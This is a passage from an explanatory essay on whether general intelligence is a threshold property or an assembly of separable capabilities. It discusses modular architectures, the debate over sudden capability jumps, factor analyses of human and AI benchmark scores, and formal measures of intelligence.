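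*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* proposes testing this kind of view by asking whether anything valuable would be missing if we had every capability that people want from AGI, but in separate narrow models. Transfer might be missing. The essay compares a system that has 1,000 capabilities and no transfer between them with one that has 100 capabilities and can extend them to slightly unfamiliar tasks. If learning each new subject helps the smaller system learn the next, it may eventually become much more capable than the larger one. If not, the larger one may well be more useful. Drexler relies on the development service for this kind of extension, so a threshold theorist could say that he has included general intelligence as one of the parts without calling it that.

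LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) comes closest to an engineering plan. It has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts what would follow from a possible action.
- **The cost module** scores how bad the predicted result would be.
- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states.
- **The actor** proposes actions.
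- **The configurator** adjusts the other five to suit the task.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores those results. The actor keeps revising the series to improve the score until it has a good plan. The system then carries out the first action or two, observes the outcome, and plans again.

LeCun proposes to join the modules through the configurator and by making every module differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in one module's output would alter the final score. Training can then send corrections back through all the modules, so engineers don't have to specify everything that each module should pass to the next. However, LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complicated task into simpler ones, an ability that is a large part of what people mean by general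 intelligence.

### Why the parts may not fit

Minsky's managers, Drexler's development service and LeCun's configurator all have much broader jobs than the parts around them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to expect this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which argued that perception and the decoding of speech are modular but that forming beliefs is not. His modules are fast, automatic and, above all, "informationally encapsulated", meaning they can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are equal.

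Fodor gave two reasons why a module restricted to its own information can't decide what to believe. The first is that any fact may bear on any conclusion, a property he called "isotropy". If you hear that a bridge has closed, you might realise that a wedding cake will be late, because you know where the baker lives. Nobody could have listed in advance every fact that might matter to the cake. The second is that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs around it. A theory that fits simply with everything else deserves more confidence than an awkward one that explains the same observations.

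In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Jerry Fodor raised a further problem for psychologists who thought the mind was modular throughout. Some of them had proposed a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Before that module can work, something has to recognise which situations are social exchanges, and it must examine every kind of situation to do so. The mechanism that assigns situations to modules has to be more general as the modules become more specialised.

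Fodor's standard is high, and people often fail to meet it. Many people would hear about the bridge and not think of the cake. A mind needs only a reliable way to find a few relevant facts among millions. The transformer partly shows how a machine might do this. In most language models, its attention mechanism lets each token draw on any earlier token in the text, whatever the subject. Fodor was therefore too pessimistic about whether machines could bring distant facts together. But a transformer is one network trained as a whole, so its success is little evidence that separately built modules could do the same.

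Assembly also gets harder as the number of components grows. If every component has to work directly with every other, *n* components need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, so four components need six, ten need 45 and 100 need 4,950. A thousand parts that all had to fit each other would make 499,500 pairs. In Hora's watch, only the ten pieces within each unit have to fit together, which makes 45 pairs for each of 111 units, or 4,995 in all, 1% as many. But this works only if most parts rarely need each other directly, as Simon thought. On Fodor's account, belief formation is the part of the mind where this condition fails.

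Even a working interface can leave out information that another component needs. Suppose a robot's vision component reports that there is a cup on the table, but not that the cup is cracked, because nobody thought to include cracks in the report. The planning component then directs the robot to pour tea into the cracked cup, even though both components are working as designed.

Some components are also difficult to define separately. A plan for moving a piano depends on how much the robot can lift and whether the van has a ramp. Planning therefore seems to require a self-model and a model of the available tools. If the planner contains those models, self-modelling and tool use are not separate from planning. If the planner and a separate self-model both store facts about the robot, they can hold conflicting values for the length of its arm. If only the self-model stores those facts, the planner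 must be able to query it for almost anything.

A defender of assembly can answer that a component can use information from another component without containing it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same search procedure for chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game to judge positions and suggest moves. So a planning procedure can be separate from the knowledge it uses. But the rules of a board game determine every legal move, whereas much of the difficulty of moving the piano is thinking of the options, such as taking off its legs or paying someone else to move it. Thinking of them depends on knowing what you and your tools can do.

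### Ways to join them

One solution is a shared workspace. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, used a "blackboard" that separate programs for sounds, words and grammar could all read and write on. Each component needs only one interface, so 100 components need 100 interfaces instead of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that consciousness works similarly, with specialised processes competing for a small workspace whose contents reach all the others. Researchers have since reported signs of workspaces inside neural networks.

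The workspace partly meets Fodor's requirement, because any fact in it can affect any conclusion. It also removes the need for a dispatcher if components can detect when they have something to contribute. But the workspace is small, so something still has to select which contributions get in. Competition between components can do that only if the winners tend to be relevant, and a component that stores facts about bridges has no obvious way to detect how relevant those facts are to a problem about a cake.

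Components could also share a language. In 1994, Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke found possible evidence of this in people. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, turned the searchers round until they were disoriented, and then let them look. Toddlers used the shape of the room but ignored the blue wall, so they often went to the opposite corner, which has the same shape. Adults used both clues. In a 1999 study by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, adults who had to repeat speech aloud while they searched behaved much like the toddlers, but adults who clapped along to a rhythm did not. This suggests that language helps people combine the two clues. Language can't be the only way to do it, though, because other researchers found that toddlers use the wall in larger rooms, and that fish and monkeys can also combine such clues.

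Engineers often connect the components of an AI system through ordinary text. For example, a model writes a search query and reads the results. This makes new components easy to add, but components can't share information that they can't put into words.

LeCun would let training find the interfaces. This handles the cracked cup best, since training can teach the vision component to report cracks if missing them leads to bad results. However, components that train together also adapt to each other's peculiarities, so replacing one may make the others work less well. Defenders of assembly who rely on learned interfaces therefore give up some separability to get integration. How much they give up is an empirical question, and researchers have measured failures in assembled systems.

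### When the last part makes the difference

Even if the parts are separable and engineers can join them, general ability could arrive suddenly when the last part is added. Simon's safe, for example, stays shut even when nine of its ten dials are set correctly.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear. He thought the gap between chimpanzees and people "lightly suggests" this. *Missing gear for intelligence*, another wiki page, distinguishes this from the idea that AGI awaits a great discovery. The missing gear might be small and easy to make, and matter only because the rest of the machine was built around it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book includes a similar possibility, that further progress could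 be very easy if someone finds a single last key insight when much else is ready.

Yudkowsky cautioned that evolution could not have built a nearly complete but useless brain and then added the last part, because every earlier version had to be useful enough to survive. Engineers don't face this restriction, since they can keep useless parts for years. If a final change did produce a great leap, Yudkowsky thought one obvious candidate was the brain's ability to model or control itself.

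In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell lists abilities that AI still lacked, including understanding language, building on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own mental activity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the list to illustrate a disagreement between Yudkowsky's colleagues and Christiano. If a system were good at perception and at everything on the list except managing its own mental activity, Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable, while Yudkowsky's colleagues would expect it to be much less so.

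The disagreement is partly about whether the abilities' contributions add up or multiply. Suppose four of the five abilities are at full strength and the fifth is at a tenth. If the abilities contribute equally and their contributions add up, the system has 82% of its full capability, and fixing the weak ability brings a modest gain. If the contributions multiply, the system has 10%, and fixing the weak ability makes it ten times as capable. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies with the task. For example, a system that can't manage its own attention might still translate a letter well but be hopeless at running a company.

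Other technologies suggest that sudden jumps are uncommon. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, guns improved fairly smoothly over centuries because a gun that lacks the latest refinement still fires. Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump because a chain reaction needs several things to be right at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports only about five verified cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano says that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work.

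AI Impacts also points out that people can often supply a missing part. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. Similarly, a person can check an AI system's plans or remember what it forgets, so the system is useful before it is complete and the last part adds less than it otherwise would. This works less well when the missing part has to keep pace with the others, because a person can't correct a system's attention a thousand times a second. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* named visual processing and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as the largest remaining gaps in the models of 2025. People can describe a picture to a model fairly easily, but doing its learning for it is much harder.

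If a system needs all its components to work, its capability could leap when engineers fill the last of these gaps, whichever one that is. Many people would then conclude that the last component was the essence of intelligence. Engineers could test this by keeping that component and removing another. If the system fails just as completely, the last component was no more important than the rest.

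## Correlations between test scores in people and in AI models

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' marks and found that boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even marks in classics and the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated at 0.66. On this scale, 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in nearly every collection of mental tests they have tried, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

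Spearman thought that every mental task draws on the same "mental energy", which people have in different amounts. He called it *g*, for general intelligence. If he was right, general ability is a single property that comes in degrees. But the same correlations can arise in other ways, some of which involve no general ability.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. They then make a table of the correlations between every pair of tests, called a correlation matrix. Principal component analysis uses this matrix to find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from one person to the next. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of all the differences in scores that it accounts for.

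In the simplest case, *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*. Every test then gets the same weight, and the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. It would explain 20% even if the tests were unrelated, because each of the five components would then explain an equal share. The first component's share mostly restates the average correlation, so a figure of 60% doesn't mean that one ability accounts for 60% of performance.

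A second or third component might be real or might be noise. To find out, statisticians often shuffle each test's scores among the test-takers, which destroys any relationship between the tests, and see how large the components are by chance. They keep only the components that are larger in the real data than in the shuffled data. Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it models only the variation that tests share and sets aside variation specific to each test.

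Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the first component's usual share in people at 40 to 60%. He also separates two meanings of *g*. One is a statistic, which is well established. It predicts school results, job performance and health, and collections of tests that psychologists built independently give values of *g* that correlate above 0.95. The other is a single mental capacity that causes the correlations, which remains a theory. A stock market index also summarises hundreds of share prices well without causing any of them to move.

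### General factors without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. Suppose the mind contains *N* small, independent elements, and the strength of each varies between people with a variance of 1. A test draws on a random selection of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of those elements' strengths. Test A draws on a fraction *p*₁ of the elements and test B on a fraction *p*₂.

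The variances of independent things add up, so scores on test A have a variance of *p*₁*N* and scores on test B a variance of *p*₂*N*. By chance, the two tests have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements in common. These are the only reason for the scores to move together, so the covariance is *p*₁*p*₂*N*. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

*p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

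With 1,000 elements and fractions of 0.4 and 0.6, test A draws on 400 elements and test B on 600, and they share about 240. The correlation is 240 divided by 490 (the square root of 400 × 600), or about 0.49.

Spearman's theory can produce the same number. If a single general ability correlates with test A at √0.4 (0.63) and with test B at √0.6 (0.77), the tests correlate with each other at 0.63 × 0.77, or 0.49. Spearman's theory can match the correlations among any number of tests in this way, so no table of correlations can distinguish the two theories. If ten tests each drew on a random half of the elements, they would correlate with each other at 0.5, and the first component would account for 55% of the variance, which is within the usual human range.

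Thomson's model only partly fits the assembly position, because the abilities can't be separated even though the elements can. If an injury destroyed all 400 elements behind test A, test B would lose about 240 of its 600. A mind could therefore consist entirely of small parts and still have no removable part for planning or for language.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. In this account, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary follows more of a maths lesson, and the lesson teaches her new words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one ends up at its own natural level plus a fraction *m* of the other's level. If the natural levels are unrelated and equally variable, the final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.47 when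 *m* is 0.25. The abilities could still be separable in an adult, because they helped each other grow earlier, during development.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They kept Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping processes but dropped his assumption that each test draws on them at random. In their theory, some processes, mainly those that control attention and hold information in mind, take part in nearly every difficult test. Others, such as rotating a shape in one's imagination, take part in only a few. The common processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of the third step of a puzzle will fail it however well she rotates shapes. The processes' contributions are therefore closer to being multiplied than added. Scores correlate because the same few bottlenecks limit so many tests. This fits the assembly position if some components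 are much more widely used than others, and a widely used component could easily be mistaken for general intelligence.

### One factor, two, three or eight

Researchers can run the same calculations on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early attempts. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors were not independent. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

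David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They first tried to group the benchmarks by the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this didn't fit the scores. The scores did fit a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the models had achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

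Later studies with newer models have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

They also adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. Overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, although that comparison covered six models. A single factor found across ten popular benchmarks may therefore partly reflect which benchmarks are popular.

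Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a more varied collection of tests. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the abilities are less closely related, because the share falls as the number of tests grows even if the average correlation stays the same.

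A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models with high values did well on tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively badly on video and very hard mathematics. Most of the models with the highest values were versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the bottom. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding and tasks with many steps. If so, company strategy explains part of the pattern in the scores.

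In another analysis, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The assembly view predicts higher correlations within categories, because similar tasks are more likely to share a component, but the difference is small. Taken at face value, these figures favour a single ability.

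Not every analysis gives one large factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The same eight reappeared when they left out 30% of the models at random. But the number of factors depends on their method, which kept every factor above a fixed size, and enough factors to cover 85% of the variance, instead of comparing each one with chance. The method also required the factors to be uncorrelated. In people, *g* usually appears as a correlation between broad abilities, so a method that rules out such correlations can split a general factor among several narrower ones.

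Kearns shows that the share of variance explained by a single factor can depend heavily on the scale used for the scores. In the scores of 4,395 models on 19 difficult language tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then converted the same scores to a scale that corrects for guessing and counts an improvement from 90% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 55%. On that scale, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

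Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size, since it disappears in a statistical model that includes both the new scale and the size of each AI model. But the 41%, 37% and 14% came from an analysis that left size out, so the new scale had already broken up the factor by itself. There can be several reasonable answers to how many abilities AI models have, and the best one depends on what the answer will be used for.

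### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger and then weaker as AI developed. He compared models on four benchmarks: MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He analyzed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
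|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer thinks that developers all relied on larger networks and more text until early 2024, so their models improved at everything together. Afterwards they began to specialise, and models used tools such as code interpreters for some of their work.

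The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test. He has slightly better evidence from adding a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share then falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. But when he pools the models and adds them in order of release, the share on the original four benchmarks hardly changes, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%.

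The correlations may also have fallen because the best models were getting close to full marks on several of these benchmarks by late 2024. When every model scores above 90%, luck and faulty questions have a large effect on the ranking, so correlations drop even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

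Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, but the average is not evidence of that. With five benchmarks like his, the subtraction produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must therefore score below it on others.

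The pairs whose correlations stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and arithmetic problems with programming at 0.53. The assembly position would predict a pattern like this, but the data cover only 19 models, and the correlation between mathematics and science was much weaker in the third period than in the second.

### A single scale, with and without people

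The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, which Epoch AI uses mainly to follow progress over time. It assumes that one dimension is enough. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply the curve rises. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 would be expected to score 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 150 would be expected to score 98% and 50%. The easier benchmark barely distinguishes this second model from an even stronger one, so the harder benchmark gives more information about the second model's capability.

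A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models' capabilities can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Chess ratings similarly make it possible to compare players who have never met but have opponents in common.

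The fit determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score, and existing scores can shift a little when new results arrive. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. In Epoch AI's published comparison, the index correlates well with most of the benchmarks behind it, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a lowest of 0.46.

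Every curve rises with capability, so a test-taker with a higher index must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is a reasonable approximation for language models, but it fails badly when people are included, because a single index can't rank people above models on some tests and below them on others. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles that are hard for many models. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, skilled people without training in the subject score about 22%, while the best model scores about 95%.

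In 2026, researchers dealt with this by extending the index to measure ability in four areas: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and the kinds of question found in older benchmarks. In their main results, the leading models were ahead of every human group in science, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts. On long practical tasks, they were roughly level with skilled generalists. The comparison on older benchmarks means little, because nobody had given those tests to the leading models.

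The four-ability version predicted held-back scores better than the single scale did, but the four abilities are less certain than this result suggests. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added two assumptions. One required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and the other favored results in which each new release in a family of models was better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently.

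The researchers assumed that abilities add up, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. They also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. It is therefore still unknown whether an AI system's abilities add or multiply.

Including people in the comparison revealed a difference that had been hard to see when all the test-takers were language models, though the models themselves hadn't changed. A general factor describes a particular group of test-takers on a particular set of tests, and a different group can produce a different result.

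### Other reasons for scores to rise together

In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Release date could play the same role for AI models as age does for children. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models from different years, even if the abilities they measure are unrelated.

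Krakauer estimated the size of this effect. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of his five benchmarks. After he removed the time trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So release date and model size explain much of the general factor, but far from all of it.

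Neither correction is complete. A correction for release date wouldn't account for differences in the computing power used for training. A rich company's model might take a hundred times as much as a small company's model released on the same day. Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in the quality of their training text.

It is debatable whether size should count as a confound. A defender of the threshold position could say that larger networks are better at everything because size increases the one ability that matters. But size could also improve many abilities separately, just as a larger budget can improve a school's results in both maths and music by paying for a better teacher in each subject.

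Training data has a similar effect. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text that mix law, chemistry, computer code and jokes. A company that collects more of this text, or filters it better, will improve its model in many subjects at once. Test questions can also leak into the text. A model trained on the answers to several benchmarks will do better on all of them, which will look like general ability.

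Developers also know which benchmarks matter to customers and journalists, and they can work on all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability controls performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each needs its own work, but companies do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

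Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in practical coding did not make its models equally good at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries could be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if improvement in one field spread freely to the rest. But training on one industry's tasks might also help with others, and the spending alone doesn't show how much.

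One possible test is to give models a task that no developer has trained them for and see whether their scores follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect it in the contingent world. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a model wasn't trained for the task.

Some of these problems hardly arise with people. Psychologists compare children of the same age, and nobody designs children to do well on a particular intelligence test. A general factor that explains 75% of the variation in AI models' scores is therefore no stronger evidence for a general ability than one that explains 50% in people's scores, and it may well be weaker.

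### What varies between models and what happens inside one

Factor analysis can also miss an important ability. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers promoting a rival method of evaluation, points out that an ability shared by nearly every model in a sample can't explain differences between them, so it won't appear as a factor. An ability that nearly every model lacks won't appear either. Legs are essential for running a marathon, but they don't explain why one runner with two legs beats another. A factor analysis of current models' scores could look the same whether all or none of them had the core of general intelligence that Ruthenis describes.

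The general factor therefore isn't the all-or-nothing property that Ruthenis and Deutsch have in mind. For example, a large general factor among calculators would show only that some calculators are better than others.

Correlations also cannot show whether abilities are separable within a single model. Expensive cars usually have better engines and more comfortable seats than cheap ones, so engine quality and seat quality correlate across cars, but removing the seats does not affect how well the engine runs. Similarly, a company could build a model from two separate networks, one for mathematics and one for law, and improve both with every release. Mathematics and law scores would correlate almost perfectly across its models, even though switching off one network would not affect the other.

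Conversely, abilities that rely on a shared process can produce uncorrelated scores. Suppose that every model in a sample uses the same planning process for both chemistry and history, and that the process works equally well in all of them. The models differ only in which facts they know, and those that know more chemistry don't tend to know more history. Their scores in the two subjects would be uncorrelated, and a researcher might conclude that the abilities are separate, even though damage to the planning process would harm both.

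Two traits can be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But if any one of them tries to type faster than usual, she will make more mistakes. In the same way, comparing models can give the wrong answer about what happens when an engineer changes one of them. To find out whether two abilities are separable in a model, researchers have to improve or damage one of them in that model and then measure the other.

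## Scoring generality as breadth across abilities

Researchers can also score a single system by how many different things it does well, without comparing it to other models. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious score of this kind. They defined intelligence as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment that a computer can simulate instead of choosing a list of tasks.

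### A sum over every environment

In their scheme, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment responds with new observations and a reward. For example, an agent might guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and win the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better by changing its guess.

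The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all the environments, and the terms are:

- *π* is the agent and *μ* is one environment.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
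- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average in environments weighted this way.

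Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 in all three scores about 0.08. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the others scores about 0.11, so the specialist outscores the generalist.

The formula contains no threshold. A little more reward in any environment raises the score, Υ, slightly, whatever else the agent can or can't do. But there could be a threshold in the agents. If one small change to an agent raised its rewards in thousands of environments, Υ would jump.

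The weights are the most disputed part. If describing a hospital takes 1,000 more bits than describing noughts and crosses, running the hospital well counts about 10³⁰¹ times less than playing the game well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. Because no procedure can always find the shortest program, Legg and Veness (2011) call the score only "asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. This makes the score hard to turn into a practical test.

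### Breadth that money can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks performance is the wrong thing to add up when scoring generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can raise a system's skill without making it better at learning, by building in the solution or supplying enough training data.

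He gives the example of a program that stores situations along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited examples, this program could play any video game well. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

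Developers could increase a system's breadth in the same way, by adding examples for chess, then tax law, then plumbing. The system would pass more tests, but the hundredth subject would take as many examples as the first. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

His formal definition averages a ratio over a chosen range of tasks. Roughly, the ratio is

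generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge developers built in, and experience is what the system learned from data. If two systems with the same priors become equally good at the same new task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. Intelligence in this sense is also a matter of degree, so Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure, not about thresholds.

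*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises François Chollet's definition of intelligence but expresses doubt that it captures everything people mean by the word. For example, an old engineer who learns new software slowly may still solve problems that her faster-learning colleagues can't.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting the moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over all the private environments. The count leaves out training data and computing power, which can vary widely between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared costs on the ARC tests and found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

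### Scores based on human abilities

Most current schemes measure AI against people. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues, grades performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The proposal places the language models of the time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. These levels are thresholds only in the way that exam grades are, since a system can pass the 50th percentile without any special change inside it.

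*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The AI version has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points.

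| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, including planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
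| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for remembering earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system's strengths often hide its weaknesses, which they call a "capability contortion". A model can seem to have a long-term memory if its user pastes in the information it needs, and it can look up facts that it would otherwise get wrong.

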